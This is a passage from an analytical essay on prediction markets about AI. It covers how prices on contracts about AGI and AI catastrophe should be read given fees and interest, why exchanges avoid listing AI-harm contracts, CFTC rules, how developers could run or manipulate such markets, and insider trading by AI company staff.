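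One substitute for a contract on extinction is a contract on a smaller disaster, such as an AI accident that kills at least a hundred people. The winners could collect, and the contract would be useful in its own right. To estimate extinction risk from it, a reader also needs the chance that a smaller disaster leads to, or comes before, extinction. If the market price implies a 20% chance of the smaller disaster, a follow-on chance of 1% implies an extinction risk of 0.2%, and a follow-on chance of 10% implies 2%. The market provides no information about this second probability. The two risks could even move in opposite directions if a disaster led governments to impose stricter controls.

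Another approach is to pay the worried person in advance. A sceptic hands over $100 now, and the worried person promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. The worried person can spend the money before the predicted end. But these terms reflect interest rates as much as beliefs. A sceptic who could earn 4% a year elsewhere breaks even if the chance of extinction is 26%, while one who could earn 7% breaks even at 1.6%.

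Such bets also depend on the worried person being able and willing to repay. An exchange normally solves this by holding the stakes, but paying the worried person in advance would be pointless if they had to deposit $200 until the bet ended.

A third proposal is to bet on a future forecast. A contract could pay $1 for each percentage point that a named panel of experts assigns to extinction in its 2028 report. It would settle soon, everyone could collect, and a risk of 0.1% would be worth 10 cents. But it would reward people for predicting the panel's estimate, so someone who discovered a danger that the panel would overlook would have no reason to bid up the price. The operator would also influence the estimate by choosing the panel.

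Tradable places in a survival refuge would not need a panel, since a buyer who gets inside can benefit from having bought one. Their price would depend partly on the refuge's comfort and the buyers' wealth, and it would reflect the risk of only those disasters that the refuge could withstand. It might therefore leave out the risk from an AI system capable of killing everyone else, since such a system might also kill the people inside.

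### The timing of AGI

Timeline contracts have moderate probabilities, but readers often subtract one price from another to find the chance of AGI in a particular year. The difference can be small. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Subtraction gives 7% for 2029 and 2% for 2030.

Suppose a trader thinks the chance that the first announcement comes in 2030 is 10%, not the 2% implied by the displayed figures. If those figures were available prices, the trader could buy Yes on "before 2031" for 73 cents and No on "before 2030" for 29 cents, a total of $1.02. The pair pays $1 whatever happens and another $1 if the announcement comes in 2030, for an expected gain of 8 cents. Two years' interest on $1.02 at 4% is also about 8 cents. If the market pays no interest on positions, a trader who expects to wait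 two years therefore has no reason to correct even a fivefold error.

### Reading one AGI contract

The Kalshi contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 stood at 44% in April 2026, with about 3.7 years to run. The trading app showed only that number, so to include a spread, suppose the best offers were to buy Yes at 43 cents and to sell it at 45.

Under Kalshi's standard formula, the fee is about 1.7 cents on either side, so a buyer pays 46.7 cents for Yes or 58.7 cents for No. People who believe the probability is between 41.3% and 46.7% have no reason to accept either offer.

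The wait until the contract resolves widens this range. The 3.5% interest Kalshi pays makes up for most of what a customer could earn at 4% elsewhere, but for much less of the return that a skilled trader gives up. The table uses the rate Kalshi paid in December 2026 and assumes that the contract resolves at the end of 2029.

| What the trader takes into account | Beliefs that give no reason to trade |
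|---|---|
| Spread only | 43% to 45% |
| Spread and fee | 41% to 47% |
| Also a 4% return elsewhere, with 3.5% from Kalshi | 40% to 48% |
| Also a 4% return elsewhere, with nothing from Kalshi | 32% to 54% |
| Also a 10% return elsewhere, with 3.5% from Kalshi | 26% to 59% |

The upper limits are somewhat too high because a Yes contract pays as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement, which could be years before the deadline, while a No contract pays only at the deadline. Traders who post their own offers and pay lower fees can also narrow the range a little.

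Because Kalshi pays interest, its AGI price is fairly informative about the chance of an announcement when customers' alternative is an ordinary savings account. If those customers all held the same belief and the assumed spread was right, a reader who took a price of 44% as the probability would be wrong by at most about four percentage points.

The same calculation gives a much worse result for a harm contract. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe has the same resolution date, fee formula and 3.5% interest, and that the best bid for Yes is 2 cents and the best ask is 3 cents. A customer who could earn 4% elsewhere buys Yes only if they think the risk is above 3.3%, and buys No only if they think it is below 0.1%. If Kalshi paid no interest, No would not be worth buying even for a customer who thought the risk was zero.

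## Which AI questions commercial platforms choose to list

The catastrophe contract in the last example was hypothetical. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to list a contract on deaths, damage or loss of control caused by AI, although they list dozens of other AI contracts. One possible reason is that an operator relying on fees should prefer questions that people trade often and that settle soon, because settlement frees customers' money for the next bet.

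Under Kalshi's formula, a customer who buys $1,000 of contracts at 50 cents each pays a $35 fee. A customer who does this every month in a market on which company has the best AI model pays $420 a year. A customer who buys $1,000 of an AGI contract at the same price and holds it until the end of 2029 pays $35 once. An operator that keeps the interest on deposits earns it in both cases, so interest doesn't offset the difference in fees.

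### Volumes on AI contracts

Sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. Sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up more than 80% of Polymarket's volume, according to Asterisk's count to March 2026. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) cites CFTC figures showing that customers with 1.55 million accounts traded about $6 billion of sports contracts on US-regulated exchanges in December 2025. Fortune put Kalshi and Polymarket bets on the football World Cup final in July 2026 at $5.7 billion.

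Most of the money bet on AI goes to contests between companies. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* shows $29.0 million of volume on a single Polymarket question, which has a separate contract for each of 25 possible answers. For comparison, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* provides Polymarket trading data from June 2026 for a contract on AGI.

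| Question | Exchange | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Who will win the World Cup final? | Kalshi and Polymarket | $5.7 billion |
| Which company will have the best AI model at the end of January 2026? | Polymarket | $29.0 million |
| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026? | Polymarket | $1.82 million |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | Polymarket | $78,000 |
| Will AI cause deaths, damage or a loss of control? | Apparently neither | None |

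The Anthropic and AGI contracts can be compared most fairly because both figures come from Struct. The Anthropic contract, on whether the company would be leading at the end of one month, attracted 23 times as much trading as the AGI contract. The AGI contract had 504 traders and about $9,100 of liquidity, the money behind the open offers on its order book. Polymarket had earned $71 in fees from it, although the exchange had charged fees on most subjects only since the end of March.

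Volume counts the same dollar every time it changes hands, so it may exaggerate the difference in what people have at risk. Open interest would be a better measure for distant dates.

High trading volume doesn't always mean that people are working hard on a forecast. About a quarter of the $29.0 million was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, whose contract resolved No. Accrue's $29.0 million is for a single question, yet it exceeds Asterisk's $25 million for all questions about the top model, so the two must count differently. Asterisk counts dollars changing hands, but Accrue may count each contract at its $1 face value. If so, a contract bought for a tenth of a cent adds $1 to the volume, a thousand times what the buyer paid.

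The existing contracts closest to AI harm concern the economy and the law, and any of them could pay out without an AI system having injured anyone. Kalshi has a contract on the Citrini scenario of an economic crisis, and Polymarket has one on the AI bubble. In April 2026, Struct showed a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027, priced at 27%.

Commercial exchanges list many contracts on harmful events. Asterisk counted 2,821 contracts useful for monitoring risks such as measles cases, bank failures and military strikes, with $3.8 billion in total volume. Of these, 199 track armed conflicts by the day or week. The median volume was $82,000, about the same as the AGI contract's, which looks small mainly because bets on the best AI model are so popular.

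Asterisk found that among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. It found no statistically significant relationship among shorter contracts. If the pattern holds for AI, bettors are putting most of their money into shorter contracts, where it improves the forecast least. The evidence is only a correlation, and the article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, an alternative to these markets.

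### What "best" and "AGI" mean in the rules

Questions about which company has the best AI model use a leaderboard called Arena, which ranks AI systems by users' votes. If two companies tie for the top score, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI. Asterisk reports that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure of which system is best, but it suits the operator because it produces a public score on a known date.

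No comparable scoreboard exists for AGI. Like Kalshi, Polymarket relies on an announcement by OpenAI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces Polymarket's rule, which accepts a statement from the company or an official representative and provides that "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used." ClearMarket grades contracts on how clearly they will resolve, and it gives this one a C. It objects that the rule lists several sources with no order of priority if they disagree, and that the outcome depends on somebody's discretion.

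To separate the chance of AGI from the chance of an announcement, let A be the chance that OpenAI attains AGI by the deadline, *t* the chance that it announces AGI by then if it has attained it, and *f* the chance that it announces AGI without having attained it. Then

chance of an announcement = A × t + (1 − A) × f

which rearranges to

A = (chance of an announcement − f) / (t − f)

The 44% price for an announcement before 2030 fits very different beliefs about AGI.

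| Chance of an announcement if OpenAI has AGI | Chance of an announcement if it doesn't | Implied chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 46% |
| 50% | 10% | 85% |
| 95% | 40% | 7% |

In the second row, OpenAI is cautious and often doesn't announce a success. In the third, it is keen to claim AGI and may use a generous definition. Readers can't tell from the price which row is closest to the truth, and OpenAI controls much of the difference between the rows.

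False announcements matter most when the true chance of AGI is small. In early June 2026, Polymarket's price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 was 12%. Someone could consider that price fair while believing that OpenAI had only a 2% chance of attaining AGI by then, an 80% chance of announcing it if it succeeded, and about an 11% chance of announcing it if it did not. Nearly nine-tenths of the price would then come from the possibility of a false claim.

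News readers rarely see this distinction. PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (2026) reported in February that traders on Kalshi were pricing "a 42% probability that OpenAI will achieve AGI before the year 2030". The article also mentioned billions of dollars at stake. That is true of prediction markets as a whole, but readers can infer little from it about a single AGI contract.

Kalshi's title makes it easy to mistake a contract about an announcement for a forecast of AGI itself. The trading app Solflare lists the contract as "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" and mentions an announcement only in the rules below. Polymarket's title, which includes the words "announces it has achieved AGI", is clumsier but accurate. A title about achieving AGI probably attracts more customers than one about a press release, so an operator has some reason to prefer it. Kalshi could easily correct its title,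 whereas any operator, commercial or not, would find it difficult to write a good test of AGI.

Contracts on announcements carry a risk of manipulation. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the CFTC has warned operators about bets on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, and told them to deal with the risk before listing such contracts. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI raises a similar problem, because a few people decide whether and when to make the announcement.

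The choice of company also affects what a reader learns. The Information noted that traders in two markets on Manifold, a play-money site, thought Google DeepMind was the developer most likely to reach AGI first. If they are right, a contract on OpenAI alone leaves out the leading candidate.

### What US law allows

An exchange licensed by the CFTC can list a new contract without waiting for approval if it certifies that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives. It can also ask for approval in advance, which takes longer but gives a definite answer.

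Congress lets the CFTC ban contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, if the commission finds them contrary to the public interest. The commission can add similar activities to the list by rule.

An exchange may go to court for the right to list contracts on a popular subject, as Kalshi did with elections. In 2023 the CFTC banned Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, saying they involved gaming and activity illegal under state law. Kalshi sued, and a federal judge struck down the ban in September 2024. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025.

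Under the CFTC's 2011 rule, an exchange "shall not list for trading" contracts on the named subjects, according to Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026). The replacement proposed in June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), would have the commission judge contracts case by case. Comments on an earlier consultation had divided largely according to the commenters' interests. Susquehanna, reportedly a market maker on Kalshi, wanted the words "shall not" removed. Eight senators wanted a complete ban on contracts about elections, war, terrorism and sport.

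The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. It takes effect 60 days after the government publishes it, so the 2011 rule remains in force until at least early February 2027. Under the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of listing, explain its concerns by day 15 and issue any ban by day 90, unless the exchange requests or accepts an extension. If it issues no order, the contract can stay listed. The agency expects to ban the "overwhelming majority" of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

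In the June proposal, the CFTC acknowledged that it can ask an exchange to suspend trading during a review but can't require it to. If the commission later bans the contract, traders' positions close. A one-week contract could therefore settle before the commission decides, while one that runs until 2030 could be banned after three months. This gives exchanges another reason to prefer questions that resolve soon, at least until the commission has ruled on a similar contract.

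In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Shaw (2026) accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the Act. A future commission that agreed with Shaw could make harm contracts harder to list.

### Could an exchange list a contract on AI-caused deaths?

Under the final rule, a contract "involves" one of the named activities only if that activity determines how the contract settles. A contract that pays if AI causes at least 100 deaths by the end of 2027 doesn't appear to mention any of them, but the deaths could result from a hospital software failure, a terrorist attack planned with AI, or an army's use of autonomous drones.

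Under the June proposal, even a neutrally worded contract counts as involving war, terrorism or assassination if such an act is one way for it to pay, unless its terms exclude that act. The CFTC gives the example of a contract on whether a foreign leader will be out of office by a certain date. This contract would count as involving assassination, but a version limited to causes such as electoral defeat, resignation and natural death would not. If the CFTC applies the final rule in the same way, what an exchange can list will depend largely on how it words its contracts.

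| Contract pays if | Likely treatment under the June proposal |
|---|---|
| AI causes at least 100 deaths in any way | Involves war and terrorism, and very likely faces a ban |
| Failures of civilian AI products cause at least 100 deaths, not counting attacks, military action or crimes | Outside the named activities, if the exclusions are clear |
| A US court finds an AI developer liable for a death | Outside the named activities, because a court's judgment settles it |
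| Reported national losses from AI-assisted fraud exceed a set amount in a year | Involves illegal activity, but probably benefits from an exception for general crime rates |

An exchange could probably list a contract on accidental deaths, and nothing in the June proposal singles out AI. But the exclusions would make the contract hard to settle. A fatal accident can lead to a charge of criminal negligence, and it might take years for a jury to decide whether a crime occurred. The exchange would also need someone to determine whether AI caused each death.

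The exclusions would also change what the price means. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing 100 deaths by the deadline, and three-fifths of that chance comes from attacks or military operations. An accurate price for the accident contract would then be 2 cents. A reader who took that price as the whole risk from AI would underestimate the risk by more than half.

A contract on loss of control over AI is hard to place in the existing legal categories. The June proposal describes terrorism as violence or destruction meant to coerce or intimidate, with some link to a political or social group or ideology, and war as military or violent activity by organised groups. If an AI system caused deaths without anyone directing it, the event would fit neither description well, and it might not be a crime if no person was at fault. The exchange would then have to establish that nobody had directed the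 system, which might be impossible soon after an incident.

Contracts on court judgments and other official acts are the easiest to list. The CFTC says that a contract on a conviction for securities fraud doesn't involve illegal activity, because the court's judgment determines the result. But such contracts have the same problem as contracts on AGI announcements. A developer might settle a lawsuit before judgment, or a court might take five years, so the price would reflect whether and when a court rules as well as the danger.

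### Profit, law and ethics

Some evidence supports the profit explanation for the missing contracts. Asterisk found that contracts on health and climate did badly without a large news story, and that no hospital system or government agency adopted the prices of Kalshi's thinly traded COVID-19 contracts. An operator might reasonably expect the same of a contract on AI accidents.

Low demand doesn't fully explain the omission of AI accidents, since Polymarket lists an AGI contract that had brought in $71 in fees, and a similar contract on accidents would cost little to list. Even a small chance of legal review could deter an operator from listing an unpopular question that the law allows. Defending a contract through a 90-day review might require weeks of lawyers' time, and EconoTimes notes that a ban could leave an operator with compliance costs it can't recover. Kalshi had good reason to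 pay for a lawsuit over elections, but $71 in fees wouldn't cover an hour of legal work.

US law is a weaker explanation for Polymarket's choices, because the company also runs an international site outside the CFTC's licensing system. Its many contracts on armed conflict show that it lists sensitive subjects when demand is strong. If law were the main obstacle, contracts on AI-caused deaths should have appeared on the international site first. Both exchanges might still avoid these contracts because they are hard to settle.

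The ethical objections concern what such contracts encourage people to do. In the June proposal, the CFTC argues that contracts on violence could give someone a financial reason to cause it, and that people who know of a plot should go to the authorities instead of trading. An engineer who discovered a dangerous flaw in an AI system might similarly buy Yes and stay silent. But a large enough purchase would raise the price, which could alert outsiders to a problem the engineer's employer wanted to hide.

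Whether the contract does more good than harm depends partly on its size. A market with $9,100 of liquidity offers little reward for either causing an accident or investigating the risk of one, and more liquidity would increase both rewards. The danger that a trader will cause the event for profit is greatest when one person could bring it about, and much smaller when the contract is on a statistic such as the number of accidents in a year.

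The CFTC also doubts that prices on war or terrorism would be accurate, because the public can't see the relevant intelligence and the people who can aren't allowed to trade. Some AI questions have the same problem, since developers' employees may know most about how their systems fail, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from betting. However, outsiders can study published safety tests and records of past accidents, so their bets on AI accidents can be based on some evidence.

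These explanations imply different outcomes. If lack of demand is the main obstacle, contracts on AI harm should appear soon after an accident gets heavy news coverage. If the cost of legal review is the obstacle, they should become more common once the CFTC has allowed one. If operators are reluctant to take bets on deaths, neither event should make much difference. Existing contracts on measles and military strikes suggest that this reluctance is not very strong.

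### The same question on different platforms

The operators of Kalshi and Polymarket decide which questions appear. On Manifold, any user can write one, which removes most of the operator's influence over selection. Few AI questions match closely enough across these sites to measure the effect of profit by comparing prices.

| Question | Platform and date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi, April 2026 | 15% |
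| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket, April 2026 | 16% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket, June 2026 | 12% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | Kalshi contract shown by Solflare | 73% |
| AGI arises before 2036 | Manifold, around the end of 2025 | About 50% |

In April, the two commercial exchanges' estimates differed by one percentage point, too little to mean anything, on questions with the same deadline and almost the same wording. Their close agreement doesn't rule out a shared error, since both exchanges earn money from trading and the same people can bet on both. Polymarket's estimate fell from 16% to 12%, so a gap of a few points between platforms could come entirely from checking them two months apart.

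The last two rows look contradictory because the commercial price gives a higher probability to an earlier date, as if paying customers were much more optimistic about AI than Manifold's traders. The difference in wording could explain the gap, but only if commercial traders thought a false announcement of AGI was quite likely. Suppose all of Manifold's 50% fell before 2031 and every company that attained AGI announced it. A price of 73% would still imply a 46% chance that some company would announce AGI if nobody had attained it. Under less generous assumptions, that chance would have to be higher.

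This may not be absurd, because any one of several companies could make the claim, using its own definition. But there are other possible explanations. Manifold's traders risk no real money, so an enthusiast can hold a mistaken view with little consequence, though someone with a neglected insight also doesn't need much money to trade on it. The two sites may attract people with different opinions about AI. The figures date from different months in a fast-moving field. And real-money prices for distant dates can drift because correcting them ties up cash for years.

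Profit could also affect the comparison indirectly, because an operator's fees and advertising help determine who trades and how much they stake. Adjusting for those differences would remove part of the effect a researcher wanted to measure. A better test would give similar groups of people the same questions with the same deadlines, and vary only how the operator earned its money. It would need many questions, because one outcome can't show which of two probabilities was better.

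Forecasting sites without betting could provide another comparison. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities instead of trading contracts. An Asterisk writer who used to work there says the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than a decade. The writer tried to compare the accuracy of real-money exchanges with that of Manifold and Metaculus, but too few of their questions overlapped.

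## AI developers as operators, employers and subjects of markets

An exchange that lists a contract on AI wants people to trade it, while a company that develops AI cares more about the contract's price. Polymarket's contract on AGI had earned $71 in fees by June 2026. If Anthropic reached a stock-market value of $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range that Polymarket's traders thought most likely, a 0.01% change in that value would amount to $150 million. Most developers would presumably like the public to see a low estimate of the chance that their products will cause a disaster, and investors to see a high estimate of the chance that they will soon reach AGI. A developer that wanted stricter regulation of its rivals might prefer high estimates of both.

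### Markets that AI developers run

Google has had two internal prediction markets. Schwartz (2024), in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, recounts that legal and political difficulties over online gambling blocked a public launch of the first, Prophit, and that Google abandoned it in 2011. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* instead says that Prophit ended because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. Employees started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020. It produced plenty of forecasts, but according to Schwartz they were hard to turn into anything decision-makers could act on.

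OpenAI has a commercial tie to the exchange Kalshi through a partnership that puts Kalshi's football odds into ChatGPT. None of these accounts mentions a market on harms from AI, and no developer is known to run or sponsor one. Most questions on Gleangen, Google's internal market, concern company secrets, so Google's staff could be betting on such harms without outsiders knowing. Evidence on how a developer's market on AI harms might behave therefore has to come from company markets on other subjects.

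### What happened at Google, Ford and a third company

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed trading at Google, Ford and a basic materials producer that the published version (2015) does not name. Cowgill helped create Google's market before becoming an economist. Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,465 Google employees traded on 270 questions, many of them about whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. The rewards were small, with Google raffling $10,000 of prizes each quarter, Ford giving away a few $100 gift certificates, and the third company only publicising its best traders.

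The markets still forecast better than the alternatives. At Ford, the average squared error of the market's weekly sales forecasts was 26% lower than the company expert's. With only 78 forecasts to compare, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google, organisers asked each product's manager to divide the possible numbers of users into five equally likely ranges. The market's error was 27% lower than that of the forecasts implied by these ranges, though the managers may have put less effort into them than Ford's expert put into predicting sales. The third company's market beat similar benchmarks by 8% to 9%.

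Google's employees were too optimistic about their own work. The bias was strongest for project deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that projects priced at a 50% chance of finishing on time did so only about a quarter of the time. Prices for product quality and user numbers showed no statistically significant optimism, and prices for outside news were too pessimistic.

Members of a project's team and their friends made more of the optimistic trades. They may have wanted to impress managers, but evidence suggests that mood also played a part. After Google's share price rose by 2%, outcomes that were good for the company were priced 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, but the effect soon faded. Software engineers and staff at headquarters tended to bet against the optimists and earned higher returns.

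The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as unsuccessful traders dropped out. But this improvement depended on questions that resolved every quarter. Employees betting on a rare AI accident might wait years to find out whether they had been too optimistic.

The third company's market had almost no bias from the start, with just 57 traders. Nearly all its questions were about outside events such as commodity prices and elections. This suggests that a developer's staff might judge the risk of an accident more accurately at a rival than at their own company.

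### The levers a developer would hold

A developer that ran a market on harm from its own products would control much more than an exchange does. Suppose the true risk of an accident is 10% and the developer wants people to see a lower figure.

| What the developer controls | How it could make a 10% risk look smaller |
|---|---|
| Opening price | Open the market at 5% and leave it there if few people trade |
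| Subsidy | Offer so little that correcting the price isn't worth anyone's time |
| Participants | Invite the sales staff but not the safety researchers |
| Wording | Count only accidents that the company confirms |
| Publication | Release the figure on a day when it is low |
| Trading on its own account | Buy No whenever the price rises |

Publication may be the easiest of these to abuse. If the price moves between 6% and 14%, a company that chooses when to quote it can report 6% without trading or lying. A promise to publish every price on a fixed schedule would prevent this.

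The company could also close the market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted internal markets after prices pointed to trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Managers may dislike an early measure of their performance, or may already know about the problem and not want other staff to find out.

Developers also have more respectable reasons to avoid some markets. Google decided against markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because those markets' prices would have been inside information. A publicly traded developer would have the same problem with a market on serious accidents.

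A developer could also use this influence to improve the markets. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that contracts such as "best AI model" are too coarse, and calls for contracts on specific benchmarks and capabilities. Few organisations could fund such markets as easily as a large AI company. In an LMSR market that opens at 10% with the liquidity parameter b set to $1 million, the sponsor would lose at most $2.3 million if the event happened.

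### Trading in its own market

Suppose the market is an LMSR with b = $1,000 and the price is correctly at 10%. To move the price to 5%, an outsider must buy 747 No contracts for $693. The outsider gains $54 if there is no accident and loses the $693 if there is one, so the expected loss is about $21.

A developer that operates the market can make the same purchase at no net cost, because its market maker gains whatever its trading account loses. It starts to lose money only when someone who knows the true risk buys Yes and brings the price back to 10%.

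| | If the accident happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who pushes the price from 10% to 5% | −$693 | +$54 | −$21 |
| Operator that does the same in its own market | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Informed trader who pushes the price back to 10% | +$693 | −$54 | +$21 |
| Operator, after the informed trader's correction | −$693 | +$54 | −$21 |

So the operator's advantage over an outside manipulator lasts only until someone corrects the price. After that, both have lost the same amount on average. The informed trader needs $54 to make the correction and expects a return of 38%, even if they hold their position until the outcome is known. The earlier correction from 5% to 2% required $916 for an expected gain of $12, a return of about 1.3%. Traders with little money can therefore correct the price more easily when a developer understates a risk than when a critic exaggerates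 one.

If traders corrected the price every time, a developer that pushed it back to 5% every working day would lose an average of about $5,200 a year over 250 rounds. It would gain about $13,500 in the likely case that no accident happened, and lose about $173,000 if one did.

These sums wouldn't deter a large company. A bigger subsidy would help, since every figure grows in proportion to b. With b = $1 million, the same campaign would cost $5.2 million on average and $173 million after an accident, which would be much harder to justify to an auditor. A rule against the operator trading in its own market would be simpler, but outsiders would need access to the trading records to check that the company obeyed it.

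### Would other traders correct the price?

Economists have argued that manipulation can make a market more accurate. Someone who buys at a price they know is wrong offers a profit to whoever trades against them. People who expect this have more reason to study the question, and the information they collect may also correct other errors. Hanson and Ryan Oprea formally modeled this argument in 2009.

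The evidence mostly suggests that prediction markets withstand manipulation. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reviews past attempts to manipulate political betting markets and finds that prices generally moved briefly and then recovered. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter in which manipulators did not affect the accuracy of prices. In another, by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami, the effect depended on how closely related the participants' information was. This matters for AI developers because their staff often know things that nobody outside can check.

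The argument also requires a reward large enough to attract people. The expected gain of $21 in the example won't persuade anyone to spend $1,000 on research. For the expected gain to cover that cost, b would have to be about $48,000. A developer could instead set b at $10, which would reduce the expected gain to 21 cents. Someone who already knew the true risk might still trade, but probably out of principle.

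In a closed market, the people who could correct the price may not be allowed to trade. Employees who take part have to bet on a system their employer owns, and a large bet on an accident could annoy the managers responsible for the product. Anonymous accounts would reduce this worry if staff trusted the anonymity. The optimism in Google's market suggests that employees' bets can be biased even when nobody manipulates the market, although its engineers did bet against their colleagues' optimism.

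A developer that manipulated a public exchange would have less control. It would need to use its own money, and anyone the exchange admitted could trade against it. But a contract on AI harm might be as thinly traded as Polymarket's AGI contract, and the developer could hold the price down for some time before enough people noticed.

### Employees who bet on their employers

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the company's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff about the dismissal earlier in the year. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

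Other people may have done the same. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as possible bets by OpenAI insiders, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 accounts with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

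In December 2025, The Information found four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11. These four modest wins could easily be luck, since a search of thousands of accounts for well-timed bets will find some that were lucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for thirteen new accounts arriving together, though their owners might have been following a rumour.

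In the largest known case, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with fraud and money laundering over bets on which names would top the company's annual list of popular searches. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that the engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. Fortune reports an allegation that the engineer first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when Google's internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. A court has yet to test these claims.

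Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's note, advises companies to check whether their confidentiality and personal trading rules cover event contracts. Some companies' rules already do, but they vary in strictness. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that the gun maker Smith & Wesson bars employees from any position connected to the company, while OpenAI bars only trades that exploit inside knowledge. OpenAI's rule lets employees who understand AI well bet on public information, but it is harder to enforce because the company has to show what the employee knew.

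Exchanges have begun to screen customers as well. In June 2026, Kalshi began scoring proposed contracts for the risk of insider trading, and product releases are among the subjects that raise the score. Before customers can trade high-risk contracts, Kalshi collects information about their employers. It said that its screening tools had blocked more than 100 potential insider trades in the first quarter of the year. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how Kalshi's enforcement staff also check social media and employment records for links between suspicious bettors and the event.

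It isn't clear how strict the employer check is. Kalshi says it can stop presumptive insiders before they place a trade, but *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the company will use the information only if it sees suspicious activity. If that is right, an engineer at an AI company who made small, unremarkable bets could escape notice.

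### What a ban on insiders costs

Banning informed people from trading deprives readers of information, which is a loss in the sense used here. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has said that the site gives people "this financial incentive to divulge information to the market." Macey and Enriques make the fullest case for letting informed people trade. They argue that share markets raise money for companies, while a prediction market produces little of value except its price, so rules that keep information out make that price less useful. They would still punish people who break a duty of confidence. One contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from about 2 to 70 cents in the hours before the announcement, and they think the price worked properly.

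It is unclear how much a ban on insider trading would reduce accuracy. Macey and Enriques cite a study of Polymarket by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who attribute most of the site's accuracy to the roughly 3% of accounts that trade skilfully on public information. They identified only 967 probable insiders among 1.72 million accounts, and found them in 6% of markets. That share could be much higher for markets on AI releases, since hundreds of employees may know a launch date.

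Insider trades also don't always inform the public. One trader made about $485,000 by betting that the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. The trader bought contracts at an average of 7.4 cents each, apparently with little effect on the price. Prosecutors have charged a US soldier with using classified information to bet on the operation against Maduro.

The value of the information matters as well as its accuracy. Readers would gain much more from learning that a model had repeatedly failed its safety tests than from learning 40 hours early that OpenAI will launch a browser, which is of almost no use to them. Almost all the known trades by suspected AI insiders concern product launches, and the exchanges apparently list no contracts on AI harm. A ban on trading by insiders therefore currently keeps out little information that the public needs, though it could keep out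 important information if harm contracts existed.

But a company has a fair claim to control its own secrets. A rival that sees the price of a "released by Friday" contract jump to 95 cents can bring its own launch forward. Macey and Enriques accept this point for contracts on specific corporate events, which they say may deserve the same scrutiny as share trading. Most contracts on AI developers concern such events.

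Their treatment of ordinary bettors is less convincing. They argue that a casual bettor who gives up because insiders keep winning loses only some entertainment. Yet they also report that the crowd supplies about 70% of Polymarket's volume and that its losses pay the skilled traders who make prices accurate. If casual bettors left, traders would earn less from research and market makers would widen their spreads. Prices could then be excellent in the last two days before a launch but poor for the months beforehand.

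A subsidised internal market avoids part of this conflict. The company pays for the information, so employees' winnings don't have to come from outsiders, and employees can bet on what they know without breaching confidentiality. For the market to help the public, someone other than the developer would have to decide which of its forecasts to publish.

### When the developer decides the outcome

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on a Thursday, two days before the deadline bettors had chosen. If it had waited until Monday, their Yes contracts would have paid nothing. A developer's choice of release date can also affect who wins the monthly contests for the best AI model. A developer with a model ready on June 28 might win the June contest by releasing it that week, or lose to a rival by waiting until July.

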